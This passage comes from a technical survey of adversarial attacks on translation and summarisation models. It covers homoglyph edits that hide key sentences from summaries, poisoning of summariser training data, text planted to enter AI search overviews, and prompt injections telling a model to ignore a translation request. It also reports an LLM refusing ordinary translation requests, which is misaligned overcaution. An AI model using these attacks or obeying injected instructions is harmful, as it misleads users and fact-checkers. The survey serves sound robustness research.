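with BLEU as the similarity $s$. Each sentence is compared with its own reconstruction, so nobody has to write a new reference. The attack that Zhang and colleagues built on this measure is WSLS, the black-box baseline in the TransFool experiments. It replaces 20% of a sentence's words and searches for the combination that lowers the round-trip score most. On Chinese news, it lowered the score by 94% for an older recurrent translator and by 96% for a Transformer.

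However, round trips don't reliably catch the error in the election example. Suppose that $g$ translates the Chinese sentence as "John Biden just won the election" both times. Each reconstruction then differs from its input in one word at the same position, "won" for "win" in the first and "won" for "lost" in the second, so the two BLEU scores are identical and $E$ is zero. A round trip can also hide untranslated words. If $f$ leaves an English phrase in English, as one translator did with the "Migration and Integration working group", $g$ may copy it back.

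A low round-trip score may also result from errors in the backward model. In one example from *Generating Authentic Adversarial Examples beyond Meaning-preserving with Doubly Round-trip Translation* (Lai, Yang and colleagues, 2022), an attack replaced the Chinese word for "huge" with the word for "light". The English translation was good, but the backward model translated it poorly back into Chinese.

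Zhang and colleagues tried to prevent this by tuning their Chinese backward model on the test sets, where it then scored 82.9 BLEU, about twice the score of either forward model. But they tuned it only on the original sentences, so it may perform worse once an attack changes them. This would also affect their tests on commercial translators. On sentences designed to fool their Transformer, the round-trip score fell from 41.8 to 17.3 for Baidu and from 38.2 to 14.7 for Bing. Since they used the same backward model throughout, an edit that leads to a bad back-translation could appear to transfer to every system.

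Lai and colleagues add a second round trip that starts from the target language. The backward model translates $f(x')$ into the source language, and the forward model translates the result again. An attack passes if the relative fall in the first round trip is large and the relative fall in the second is small:

$$\frac{s(x, g(f(x))) - s(x', g(f(x')))}{s(x, g(f(x)))} > \beta, \qquad \frac{s(y, f(g(y))) - s(f(x'), f(g(f(x'))))}{s(y, f(g(y)))} < \gamma$$

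Suppose both thresholds are 0.5 and the first round-trip score falls from 0.60 to 0.20, a relative fall of 0.67. The reference's round trip scores 0.55. If the attacked output scores 0.50, the relative fall is 0.09. The backward model seems to have translated the output properly, so we attribute the error to the forward model and the attack passes the test. If the attacked output scores 0.20, the relative fall is 0.64 and the attack fails.

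The extra condition removed 23% of the examples for Chinese to English, 13% for English to German and 11% for English to French. These shares depend on the thresholds. For Chinese, the threshold $\beta$ was only 0.01, so almost any fall in the first round trip was enough to meet it.

Lai and colleagues acknowledge that the second condition also discards some real errors, because the second round trip uses the forward model again. If that model fails on the return translation, the evaluator can't tell its failure from the backward model's.

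They also report that stricter values of $\gamma$ select more effective attacks. On one Chinese test set, translations of the altered sentences scored 11.2 BLEU against edited references without the second condition, and 8.0 with $\gamma = -10$. But such an extreme threshold selects unusual sentences. The relative fall is below −10 only if the attacked output's round-trip similarity is more than eleven times the reference's. Since no similarity can exceed 1, the reference's must be below about 0.09. The lower BLEU score may therefore come from sentences that the models already translated badly.

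### Learned judges

A learned measure of translation quality such as CometKiwi can replace the round trip and needs no backward model, because it compares the new translation directly with the new input. It should also detect the election error that a round trip can miss, provided the wrong word lowers its score.

A low score doesn't show whether the input still made sense. Zogaj and colleagues found with CometKiwi and Sentinel that an optimiser can exploit a judge's errors and that two judges can disagree, so human ratings of a sample remain a useful check.

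An evaluator could use a general language model to check something narrower than overall quality, such as whether the altered text still means that nobody was arrested. But this judge may make the same mistakes as the translator if their training data are similar. The evaluator would need to test it on altered sentences, because a judge that agrees with people on ordinary text may still misjudge misspelled or ungrammatical input.

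### Are some models harder to attack?

Cheng and colleagues call sequence-to-sequence models more robust than image classifiers, partly on the evidence that successful attacks on the former need larger and more visible changes. Visibility is a poor basis for this comparison because any change to a word is visible, however the model responds.

A text classifier would be a fairer comparison, since it takes the same kind of input but has only a few possible outputs. Henderson and colleagues give an example in which adding "fiorentino brio" to a short film review moved a sentiment classifier from 98% confidence in one label to 98% confidence in the other. Seq2Sick also changed about two words to insert one keyword into a summary, and it almost always succeeded. The tasks and their standards of success differ, but these results don't suggest that generating text makes a model much harder to attack.

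If 44% of keyword successes are correct translations, as the audit of invalid attacks suggests, the models are more robust than the published attack success rates imply. But TWGA's results show that an attacker can often make a translation model drop a word that is still in the input, which is harder than most of the earlier tasks.

Researchers also disagree about which kind of sequence-to-sequence model is more robust. Cheng and colleagues found that Seq2Sick succeeded less often on a Transformer than on an LSTM, but their Transformer used word pieces while their LSTM used whole words. Michel and colleagues tested both designs with both kinds of vocabulary. The table gives the relative fall in chrF after three edits, averaged over their three source languages.

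| Type of edit | LSTM, words | Transformer, words | LSTM, word pieces | Transformer, word pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 25.5% | 25.0% | 26.3% | 24.8% |
| Nearest neighbours (kNN) | 15.3% | 19.8% | 16.1% | 18.7% |
| Character swaps | 24.2% | 22.2% | 19.2% | 17.7% |

The Transformers lost slightly less from unrestricted edits and character swaps, but more from nearest-neighbour replacements. The pattern is the same for words and word pieces, so the choice of vocabulary doesn't explain it. Vocabulary did greatly affect the results for character swaps, which did less damage to models that read word pieces. That fits the explanation that a word-level model loses a misspelled word completely.

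The kNN result may be partly due to each model's neighbours coming from its own embeddings, which gave the two designs different replacement words. In five of the six comparisons, the Transformer's altered inputs were less similar to the originals. If its neighbours were worse synonyms, some of its extra losses could come from correct translations of sentences that had changed more.

Zhang and colleagues avoided part of this problem by taking replacement words from a separate language model and scoring round trips. Their Transformer still lost a slightly larger share of its round-trip score than their recurrent model, even with random replacements by similar words (49% compared with 43%). However, the Transformer started from a much higher score, 62 compared with 47. If a weak back-translation pulls both models' scores down towards the same low level, the model that starts higher loses a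 larger share.

In Wu and colleagues' stricter setting, the Transformer was harder to attack than the LSTM with every method except Targeted Flips, where the difference was less than one percentage point. They trained both models on the same 31 million sentence pairs with the same word pieces, but the Transformer translated much better, with a BLEU score of 38.7 compared with 27.5. A translator that is more certain of the right word is harder to mislead, so the Transformer may have been harder to attack because it was better trained for the task, not because of anything specific to its design.

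## What is different about attacking a summariser?

Unlike a translation, a summary should leave out most of the source. Two good summaries of the same article may have few words in common, so an attack can change most of the output without causing an error. A summary can also be fluent but false, so changing one name can do more harm than rewriting the whole summary.

Suppose an article reads: "Anna Reed, the mayor of Leeds, closed the city's main bridge on Monday after engineers found cracks in two supports. Her deputy, Tom Hall, had opposed the decision. Repairs will take six weeks." The clean summary is "Anna Reed closed the bridge after engineers found cracks". The table shows three summaries that an attack might produce. The second column gives their scores on the simplest form of ROUGE, which counts single words.

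| New summary | Clean summary's words recovered | New summary's words found in the article | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom Hall closed the bridge after engineers found cracks | 7 of 9 | 9 of 9 | False |
| Anna Reed closed the bridge | 5 of 9 | 5 of 5 | True, but omits the danger |
| Damaged supports force mayor to shut Leeds crossing | 0 of 9 | 3 of 8 | True and complete |

Both counts put the summaries in the wrong order. The false summary scores highest, and the good one scores lowest.

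Word overlap is more useful on summaries that nobody has attacked, because an attacker can choose errors that overlap misses. *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dusek and Mahamood, 2025) found that, for short hotel descriptions written by language models, word overlap had a correlation of 0.63 with human judgments of faithfulness, and often did better than more complex measures.

### Keeping the opening sentences out

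News articles usually begin with the most important facts, so summarisers trained on them learn to favour the opening sentences, a tendency called lead bias. *Attacks against Abstractive Text Summarization Models through Lead Bias and Influence Functions* (Thota and Nilizadeh, 2024) describes an attacker who plants a false story in several news outlets and wants to hide it from fact-checkers who rely on summaries. The attacker aims to keep the opening sentences out of the summary.

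The attack does not minimise a loss. The summariser receives several documents together, and the attacker edits the first two or three sentences of the first one. When editing characters or words, the attacker picks words that are distinctive of the text and also appear in the summary, which requires only black-box access.

Thota and Nilizadeh tried eleven edits:

- inserting, deleting or swapping characters, or replacing one with a homoglyph (a character that looks almost the same)
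- deleting a word, replacing it with a synonym, or writing it in homoglyphs
- paraphrasing a sentence, writing it in homoglyphs, or moving it to the end of its document
- moving the whole first document to the end

The experiments covered three chatbots and three summarisers, BART, T5 and Pegasus, each of which was trained further on 2,000 examples. The two datasets were MultiNews, which contains groups of news articles with human-written summaries, and Multi-XScience, which contains scientific abstracts. The table gives the percentage of MultiNews summaries that included the opening sentences.

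| Edit | BART | T5 | Pegasus | GPT-3.5 | Claude Sonnet | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4 | 82.6 | 82.7 | 92.7 | 91.5 | 94.9 |
| Delete a character | 17.4 | 20.5 | 24.4 | 92.1 | 91.5 | 92.9 |
| Use a synonym | 36.2 | 43.6 | 38.6 | 87.3 | 90.2 | 89.3 |
| Write a word in homoglyphs | 16.3 | 17.7 | 18.2 | 36.6 | 64.7 | 32.9 |
| Paraphrase the sentence | 13.8 | 26.6 | 24.5 | 83.5 | 87.9 | 75.8 |
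| Move the sentence to the end | 20.2 | 15.4 | 12.1 | 28.7 | 34.6 | 16.4 |
| Move the document to the end | 10.9 | 9.2 | 14.6 | 21.7 | 19.0 | 11.9 |

The chatbots coped with misspellings, which made the three smaller models drop the sentence most of the time. Homoglyphs worked on all six, probably because a word written in them reaches the model as a string of unfamiliar tokens. The last two rows are the best evidence of lead bias, because these edits change only the position of the text. (These are all older chatbots, so the figures may not apply to current ones.)

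In one example, an article begins with the news that a Russian city hosting World Cup matches has asked residents to shower in pairs to save water. When the attacker wrote "save" in homoglyphs, the summary omitted the request. The summary was still accurate and fluent, so a check for false statements would have missed the omission.

It's less clear that edits to the opening sentences matter more than edits elsewhere, since Thota and Nilizadeh don't report the same edits on later sentences. Edits to the opening also have more to remove, because those sentences are nearly always in the clean summary. The paper's measure checks whether the edited sentences are "present" in the summary, but a summariser that writes its own sentences rarely repeats one exactly. Paraphrasing removed BART's opening sentences slightly more often than deleting a character did, but it lowered the ROUGE score much less,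 from 0.325 to 0.240, while deleting a character lowered it to 0.172. Some of the summaries may have kept the paraphrased content in words that the check didn't match. At least one edit also changes the meaning, by replacing a court "hearing" with "listening".

In *Summarization Attack via Paraphrasing (Student Abstract)*, Li and Liu claim that replacing words rarely affects advanced summarisers, because these models use information from whole sentences. The synonym results support this for the chatbots but not for the three smaller models. An attacker also doesn't have to rely on sentence position. In *Assessing LLMs for Zero-shot Abstractive Summarization Through the Lens of Relevance Paraphrasing*, Askari, Chhabra and colleagues (2025) identify and paraphrase the sentences that contribute most to an ideal summary, wherever they appear.

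Position bias takes other forms too. In summaries of long legal cases, *ARC* (2025) found that language models cover arguments near the beginning and end better than those in the middle, so the middle may be the best place to hide something from the summary. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) varied whether a left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning article came first in a group of news articles. The ROUGE score typically changed by less than 0.02, which the paper takes as a sign that recent models are robust to position. But a summary can lean towards the first article without losing much overlap with the reference summary, which is what ROUGE measures. According to *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025), earlier work on tweets in different dialects found that summaries could favour whichever group came first.

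In a follow-up paper, Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, measure the relative increase in exclusions:

$$\text{SAP} = \frac{E_{\text{adv}} - E_{\text{clean}}}{E_{\text{clean}}}$$

where $E$ is the percentage of opening sentences missing from the summaries, after the attack and before it. This figure depends heavily on the starting point. In the 2024 results, moving the first document to the end raised BART's exclusions from 12.6% to 89.1% and Gemini's from 5.1% to 88.1%. The final percentages are almost equal, but the SAP is 6.1 for BART and 16.4 for Gemini, so the model that was better at the start looks far more fragile.

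### Getting text into the summary

Other attackers want a summariser to include their text. *Exploring LLM biases to manipulate AI search overview* (2026) describes a language model trained to rewrite the short extracts in search results so that an AI-written overview will select and cite them. The paper then tests ways to get irrelevant or harmful text into the overview's sources. Adding the text to the extract failed because the rewriting model did not use it. Adding it to the page's title failed because the overview left that page out. The attack worked when the text was added to the reference extracts that guided the rewriting model. Some of it then appeared in the rewritten extract, and the overview cited that search result. The test used the same overview system that had provided the training reward, so the attack might not have worked on a different system.

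People can do something similar without a computer. Evron and Schneier (2025), in *Manipulating the Meeting Notetaker*, expect participants in meetings to repeat key points and use stock phrases so that AI notetakers record their views as important. This is a prediction, not an experiment. For these attackers, success means inclusion, and the text they get included may be perfectly true. (An attacker can also hide instructions in a document, which *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* discusses for summaries of public debates.)

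### Tampering with the training data

The 2024 paper on lead bias also includes a data poisoning attack, which changes a summariser's training examples instead of its input. The attacker needs white-box access to a model because they use influence functions to choose which examples to change.

An influence function estimates how the model's loss on a test example would change if one training example counted for slightly more. With $g_{\text{train}}$ and $g_{\text{test}}$ for the gradients of the two losses with respect to the model's parameters, the estimate is

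$$I = -\, g_{\text{test}}^{\top} H^{-1} g_{\text{train}}$$

where $H$ is a matrix of second derivatives that accounts for the curvature of the training loss. Without $H$, this is just the negative dot product of the gradients. If they point the same way, learning from the training example also lowers the loss on the test example. If they are at right angles, it has no effect. $H$ is too large to invert for a language model, so Thota and Nilizadeh used an approximation called DataInf.

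The researchers ranked the 2,000 training examples by influence and replaced the summaries of between 50 and 1,000 of them. GPT-3.5 wrote one set of replacements, which reversed the sentiment of the originals, and GPT-2 wrote another, which added toxic remarks. The researchers then trained the summarisers on the altered data and used a sentiment classifier to compare each summary's sentences with the matching sentences in the source.

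Reversed summaries had little effect when they made up 5% of the data, but at 30% they strongly affected all three models. In one test, T5 was trained on data in which the examples most influential for BART had been poisoned. Poisoning 10% of the MultiNews data inverted 23% of T5's summaries, and poisoning 20% inverted 80% of them. One poisoned model summarised a robbery report by writing that thieves "have not stolen more than 2 million worth of books" and negating nearly every other detail.

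The benefit of choosing influential examples is unproven, because Thota and Nilizadeh don't compare them with randomly chosen ones. When half the training summaries contradict their articles, almost any choice of examples should work. The attack's success across models also suggests that the exact choice may not matter much.

As a side effect, poisoning made the models copy sentences from the source instead of writing their own. BART began doing this when 7.5% of its data was poisoned, and the other two models did so at 10%. A measure of factual accuracy might miss this change, since a copied sentence usually agrees with its source.

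Thota and Nilizadeh's 2026 paper adds a subtler kind of poisoning that aims to cause factual errors. They use GPT-5-mini to change one name, place, date or number in a training summary while keeping its style and length the same. To detect the resulting errors, they use AlignScore, a model that estimates from 0 to 1 how well a document supports a summary. Unlike overlap, AlignScore should penalise "Tom Hall closed the bridge", provided it detects the wrong name.

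### Preferring the wrong name

A summariser may be close to naming the wrong person even when its summary is correct. *FRSUM* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) tests for this without changing the article. It gives the model the article and the part of the reference summary that comes before a name or number, then compares the probability of the correct name or number with those of others from the same article. The paper calls a model factually robust if the correct one is more probable than any of these substitutes.

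Let $s$ be the correct fact, $A$ the set of substitutes, and $s_{1:t}$ the first $t$ tokens of $s$. The attack's score is

$$d(s, A) = \frac{1}{|s|} \sum_{t=1}^{|s|} \max_{a \in A} \max\big\{0,\; p(a_{1:t}) - p(s_{1:t})\big\}$$

and the attack succeeds if the score is above zero, which happens if any substitute leads at any step.

Suppose the reference summary of the bridge article is "Leeds bridge shuts on orders from Anna Reed". After "from", the model gives "Anna" a probability of 0.40 and "Tom" 0.45. It then gives "Reed" 0.95 after "Anna" and "Hall" 0.60 after "Tom". The full names therefore have probabilities of 0.38 and 0.27, so the correct name is more likely overall. But "Tom" leads by 0.05 at the first step, so the score is 0.05 / 2 = 0.025 and the attack succeeds. This result is sensible for greedy decoding, which would start with "Tom", but beam search might well recover the correct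 name.

The next table compares the attack's success rate with the percentage of summaries that human raters judged incorrect. Both datasets contain news, with one-sentence summaries in XSum and longer ones in CNN/DailyMail. The first model is a Transformer trained from scratch, and the others were pretrained on general text.

| Model | XSum, attack success | XSum, incorrect summaries | CNN/DailyMail, attack success | CNN/DailyMail, incorrect summaries |
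|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 53.1% | 96.9% | 48.0% | 74.8% |
| BERTSum | 40.1% | 83.7% | 33.4% | 27.2% |
| T5 | 37.3% | 82.0% | 37.5% | 26.7% |
| BART | 26.7% | 66.7% | 29.0% | 24.7% |
| PEGASUS | 22.4% | 60.7% | 28.3% | 13.3% |

Within each dataset, the attack ranks the models almost exactly as human raters do, but this agreement doesn't hold across datasets. PEGASUS resisted the attack better on XSum than on CNN/DailyMail, but made errors in more than four times as many summaries on XSum. One reason is that models trained on XSum often invent names that aren't in the article, while the attack tries only names that appear in it. Another possible reason is that the human ratings come from three studies, which may have had different standards.

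Wu, Li and colleagues then turned the attack into a training method. They add a hinge loss to the usual log-loss, with a margin $\gamma$ between the log-probabilities of the correct fact and its strongest substitute:

$$\max_{a \in A} \max\big\{0,\; \log p(a_{1:t}) - \log p(s_{1:t}) + \gamma\big\}$$

While computing this loss, the method also shifts the encoder's representation of the article in the direction that makes the correct fact less likely. The model therefore has to learn to prefer the right name under worse conditions than it will normally face.

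For T5, the attack's success rate fell only from 37.3% to 35.7% on XSum and from 37.5% to 36.4% on CNN/DailyMail. The human evaluation was much more favourable. In 100 CNN/DailyMail summaries, the average number of errors that the training targets, mainly wrong names and numbers, fell from 27.5 to 14. On XSum, it fell by about a fifth (the paper's own figures differ slightly), but the number of names and other details from outside the article stayed at about 35. Oddly, errors on CNN/DailyMail halved while the attack's success rate hardly moved. Either the small sample exaggerates the improvement, or the training helps in ways the attack doesn't measure.

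### Slant without a false sentence

A summary can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. Jachim, Sharevski and Pieroni (2021), in *"TL;DR:" Out-of-Context Adversarial Text Summarization and Hashtag Recommendation*, built a summariser that makes ordinary news articles look liberal or conservative. Here the attack is in the model, and the article stays the same. The summariser copies sentences from the article and chooses them by the score

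$$\text{score}(s) = p^x \sum_{w \in s} n_w$$

where $n_w$ is the number of times word $w$ appears in the article and $p$ is the probability, according to a classifier, that the sentence has the wanted slant. A further factor reduces the scores of long sentences.

The attacker controls the slant with $x$. Suppose one sentence has a word count of 40 and a probability of 0.3, and another has a word count of 20 and a probability of 0.6. With $x = 0$, the slant has no effect and the first sentence scores higher, 40 to 20. With $x = 1$, both score 12. With $x = 2$, the second scores higher, 7.2 to 3.6. An attacker could raise $x$ gradually so that regular readers don't notice the change.

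Jachim and colleagues trained the classifier on sentences from Vox, a liberal source, and Breitbart, a conservative one. They report 93% precision and recall for summaries of political articles, but these figures measure how well the classifier distinguishes Vox sentences from Breitbart sentences, not whether readers find the summaries slanted. The classifier may also respond to the sites' writing styles. It gave a made-up sentence attacking Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's "terrible green new deal" an 88% chance of coming from Breitbart, but the words that contributed most to that score were "life" and "way".

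The 2026 poisoning paper tries to measure slant in how a summary portrays groups of people. Thota and Nilizadeh count the negative or harmful descriptions near mentions of each group, and subtract the lowest count from the highest. A summary with three such descriptions of women and one of men scores 2. The score does not account for the article, so an accurate summary of a report that criticises one group can score high. It also misses flattering slant, such as always describing men as leaders, which is one of the paper's examples of what an attacker might do.

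Editing the input can also slant a summary. In an example from *AdvSumm* (2025), changing a person's name was enough to make the summary biased and unfaithful.

### When the summary ought to change

In *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization*, Paschali, Aali and colleagues (2026) use edits that should change the output, like "lost" for "win" in the election example. They change the meaning of a radiologist's conclusions, for example by replacing "mild" with "severe", and check whether a summary for patients changes accordingly. This avoids having to prove that two texts mean the same thing, but the evaluator has to know exactly what changed, so the substitutions come from a dictionary of 247 terms that a radiologist had checked. In a separate test, the researchers remove whole conclusions.

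Six language models summarised 300 reports before and after the edits, and GPT-5 judged the summaries. It first listed each finding with its location, severity and certainty. It then checked whether the summary reflected the edits, whether it kept the unaltered facts and the original level of certainty, and whether it added anything unsupported.

GPT-5-mini kept the unaltered facts most reliably. After substitutions, its summaries fully reflected the edits in 39% to 40% of cases and partly reflected them in another 42% to 43%. It missed 24% of changes to anatomical terms, 22% of changes to the degree of certainty, and 21% of changes to descriptive words such as "substantial". Removals were much easier, because once a conclusion is gone, a model fails only if it invents something. GPT-5-mini's summaries reflected removals in 87% to 90% of cases.

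Some of the missed changes may be legitimate omissions. The study records a miss when a substitution doesn't produce a difference between the two summaries, which also happens if neither summary mentions that detail. Some tests changed up to 16 terms in one report, and a patient may not need every anatomical term. But omitting the severity or certainty of a finding could matter a great deal to them.

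Verdicts on whether a summary is faithful are also uncertain. On 105 cases, GPT-5's agreement with each of two radiologists was 0.55 to 0.56, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the radiologists' agreement with each other was 0.53. The model therefore did about as well as a second radiologist, but the radiologists often disagreed with each other.

Language models can be biased judges. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) found that they tend to prefer machine-written summaries to human ones, which could hide the damage if an evaluator compares an attacked summary with a human reference. An evaluator can test a judge by giving it text with errors in known places. *Beyond Scores* (2026) creates such errors by swapping names, numbers and dates or adding negations, and records which words changed. A judge that misses a swapped name in this test can't be trusted to count an attacker's successes.

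## What happens to these objectives when the model is a large language model?

A large language model translates or summarises a text when instructed to. The instruction and the text enter the model as one sequence of tokens, and with a different instruction the same model would answer questions about the text or write a reply to it. If $c$ is the instruction and $x$ the text, the probability of an output $y$ is now $P(y \mid c, x)$. The model still computes it token by token, so an attacker with white-box access can use every loss described so far. But language models often sample their outputs, so an attack with a low loss may succeed on one run and fail on another, and some attacks on these models don't use a loss.

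### Success becomes a probability

Greedy decoding and beam search normally give the same output for the same input. Sampling picks each token at random according to its probability, so an altered text can produce a wrong translation on one attempt and a correct one on the next. An attacker who can try repeatedly doesn't need a high probability of success on each attempt. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, at least one of ten independent attempts will succeed about 65% of the time.

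A hinge loss with a small margin is a poor guide to this probability. Suppose that only the clean word and one rival have a real chance at some position, and the rival's logit leads by 0.5. Greedy decoding always picks the rival, but sampling still picks the clean word 38% of the time. If a ten-word output has the same lead at every position, and the positions are independent, fewer than 1% of samples differ from the clean output everywhere. The lead would have to be about 2.6 for this to happen half the time. The keyword attack suffers much less because the word has to appear only once. (Sampling at a low temperature, which exaggerates the differences between logits, brings the results closer to greedy decoding.)

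### A chosen string or a judge's score

Attack objectives for language models mostly take one of two forms. In the first, the attacker chooses an output $y^*$ and minimises its negative log-probability, given the altered text $x'$:

$$L_{\text{string}}(x') = -\log P(y^* \mid c, x')$$

In the second, a judge gives each output a score $S(y)$ between 0 and 1 for how well it meets the attacker's goal, and the attacker maximises the average score over the outputs that the model might produce:

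$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P(\cdot \mid c, x')}\,[S(y)]$$

The judge can be another model or a simple rule. If $S$ is 1 for $y^*$ and 0 for everything else, the expected score is the probability of $y^*$, and the two objectives agree. If $S$ is 1 whenever a keyword appears, the expected score is the probability that the keyword appears anywhere, which the keyword loss approximates by using only the position where the keyword is easiest to produce. The non-overlapping loss corresponds to a rule that gives 1 to outputs that differ from the clean one at every position. The earlier losses are therefore differentiable substitutes for particular judges.

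The expected score is harder to optimise than the string loss because the judge scores finished text. An attacker usually has to estimate the expected score by generating outputs and averaging their scores. If 10 of 20 samples succeed, the standard error of the estimated rate is 11 percentage points, so the attacker can't tell whether an edit has raised the true rate from 50% to 55%. The string loss can be computed exactly in one pass through the model, without sampling.

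But the string loss can favour the wrong edit. Suppose an attacker wants a greeting to come out as a threat and chooses "attack them" as the target. Two possible edits give these probabilities:

| Output | Edit A | Edit B |
|---|---|---|
| "attack them" | 5% | 1% |
| "hurt them" and other threats | 1% | 30% |
| Harmless translations | 94% | 69% |

The attacker picks edit A because its string loss is lower, at 3.00 compared with 4.61 for edit B. But A produces a threat 6% of the time and B 31% of the time, so a judge that recognises threats would rate B higher.

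The model can also produce the target string without the outcome the attacker wants. A translation that begins with "attack them" may continue "is what he told us never to do". An attacker who targets only the first few words has no control over the rest, which can vary between attempts when the output is sampled. The same mismatch occurs in research on models' refusals, and Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *NonTextual Target Attack*, argue that a fixed target string covers only a narrow part of the outputs an attacker would accept.

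A judge-scored objective avoids this problem but inherits the judge's mistakes, as Zogaj and colleagues found when their rewriting model learned to repeat phrases that scored well. Some evaluators keep a target sentence and score how close the output is to it in meaning. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* uses semantic similarity this way, so the output "hurt them" would get credit when the target is "attack them". Optimising the altered audio over more languages also made it work better in languages not used in the optimisation, which suggests that the attack affects the model's representation of meaning as well as particular words.

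### Misspelled input

Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, found that the best translation models of the time failed on moderately misspelled text that people could read easily. Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, tested four kinds of system for the same weakness. OPUS is a family of small translation models, each trained on one language pair. NLLB is a dedicated translation model with 3.3 billion parameters that covers 202 languages. Tower is a language model with 7 billion parameters tuned for translation, and GPT-3.5 is a general language model.

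Peters and Martins put one random spelling error into between 10% and 100% of the words. They scored the translations with COMET, a learned measure of quality, and gave it the original source sentence instead of the misspelled one. From the results they estimated how many points each system would lose if every word contained an error:

| Error and direction | OPUS | NLLB | Tower | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
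| Swapped letters, English to French | 71.0 | 21.8 | 18.7 | 4.5 |
| Swapped letters, French to English | 66.0 | 20.8 | 27.6 | 5.9 |
| Swapped letters, Korean to English | 50.0 | 22.9 | 26.2 | 20.9 |
| Neighbouring key, English to French | 73.4 | 25.1 | 27.1 | 8.2 |
| Doubled letter, English to French | 47.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 1.3 |

On clean English-to-French text, the four systems were within 1.1 points of each other, so a good score on clean text is a poor guide to robustness. NLLB, a dedicated translator, did about as well as Tower, so these results don't show that language models are more robust than dedicated translators. Size and the number of languages don't fully explain the differences either. A version of NLLB with 1.3 billion parameters was almost as robust as the larger one, while M2M, another multilingual translator of about the same size, was affected nearly as badly as OPUS. Peters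 and Martins leave the cause open.

The way a system splits words into pieces can't be the main reason some systems handle misspellings better than others, though a misspelling can replace familiar pieces with unfamiliar ones. Tower splits Korean words very finely, and about half of its pieces stay the same when two letters are swapped in every word, compared with just over a quarter for NLLB. Yet swapped letters in Korean hurt NLLB slightly less than Tower.

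The newer systems also fail differently. NLLB and GPT-3.5 kept producing fluent English as the number of errors in the French text rose, so a reader gets less warning that the translation is wrong.

The models ranked similarly on real social media posts. Peters and Martins translated English posts into German, both as written and after people had corrected them, and compared the predicted quality of the translations. The uncorrected spelling lowered the score by 6.5 points for OPUS, 2.7 for NLLB, 1.7 for Tower and 1.2 for GPT-3.5.

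More recent models still lose quality when their input contains typos. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, tested 18 open models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 families on several tasks, including translation. Their typos imitate real typing mistakes, such as hitting a neighbouring key on the language's keyboard. For the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, the average translation score across English, German, French and Hindi was 35.4 with one typo per ten words, 31.4 with four and 29.7 with seven. At the highest rate, typos that ignored the keyboard layout lowered the score further, to 24.2. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the models were already exposed to realistic typos in training, but an attacker can use unrealistic ones.

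The Gemma models handled errors better when translating from English than into it, as Tower did with swapped letters. Tuning the models to follow instructions raised their scores on clean text without making them more robust. With one typo per ten words, the smallest Gemma model lost 9.9% of its score across all the tasks and the largest lost 3.7%, while the smallest and largest Qwen models both lost 5.7%.

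### Edits chosen by gradient

Both studies use random typos, so they show how models cope with careless users and give only a lower limit on the damage an attacker could do. *How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares random token replacements with ones chosen by HotFlip, an older attack that ranks replacements by gradient. Four sizes of GPT-2 and two of Qwen2.5 were given a text to continue, and in all six models HotFlip did more damage than random replacements at the same positions. On Ebrahimi and colleagues' German translator, by contrast, random character edits did nearly as much harm as chosen ones. If random errors no longer ruin the output, the choice of edit should matter more, but the tasks and kinds of edit are too different to confirm this.

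The same experiments give another reason to distrust the log-loss as an untargeted objective, because it rose more for the replacement that changed the output less. Replacing half the tokens at random raised GPT-2's log-loss from 3.9 to 10.2 and changed its output by 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing half the characters raised the log-loss only to 6.7 but changed the output by 0.93. Chan and colleagues' formula suggests that they measured the log-loss of the altered text itself. If so, random tokens would raise it simply because they are unpredictable, whatever the model writes next.

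The closest comparison for summaries comes from Thota and Nilizadeh, who found that deleting characters made small summarisers drop the opening sentences but hardly affected three chatbots.

Language models can also refuse to translate. *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B refused 3% of requests on one set of social media posts, typically because it treated the content as offensive or harmful. The rate rose to as much as 8% when the prompt included translation guidelines, probably because they included an instruction to preserve profanity. An attacker who wants to keep a text from being understood might therefore only need to add something offensive, though the study didn't test this. A refusal would count as a complete success under the non-overlapping loss.

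### Text that the model follows as an instruction

Large language models are vulnerable to prompt injection, an attack in which the text contains an instruction that competes with the user's or developer's. Suppose someone asks a language model to translate a message into German, and the message says to ignore the translation request and answer a question. The correct output is the message in German, but the model may answer the question instead. A dedicated translation model may translate the message badly, but it has learned only to translate. The attacker writes the instruction in ordinary language and needs no gradients, logits or search.

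Validity is rarely in doubt here, because an instruction can be translated like any other sentence. The practical difficulty is that a model asked to translate an instruction may follow it instead. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) uses a translation prompt that includes a rule against following anything in the source text.

Sun and Miceli-Barone (2024), in *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, measured how often this happens. They took questions from TruthfulQA, a test of factual knowledge, and translated them into German, French, Romanian and Russian with mBART-50, a dedicated translation model that does not tend to answer questions. They then added a one-sentence instruction to each question to answer it instead of translating it. They tested versions of GPT-3, InstructGPT, T5, FLAN-T5 and Llama 2.

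They counted an output as a translation if it ended with a question mark. BLEU was unsuitable for this. In one of their examples, an answer to the question scored 39 because it repeated most of the question's words, while a good translation scored 23. The table gives the average share of outputs that ended with a question mark.

| Direction | Question alone | Question with instruction |
|---|---|---|
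| German to English | 90.4% | 62.9% |
| French to English | 92.6% | 73.4% |
| English to German | 73.1% | 48.6% |
| English to French | 73.9% | 54.5% |

Sun and Miceli-Barone conclude that English questions distract the models more because English dominates their training data. But the gap between translation directions is about as large without the added instruction, which lowered the figures by 19 to 28 points regardless of direction. The averages also cover different sets of models, because T5 and FLAN-T5 translated only from English.

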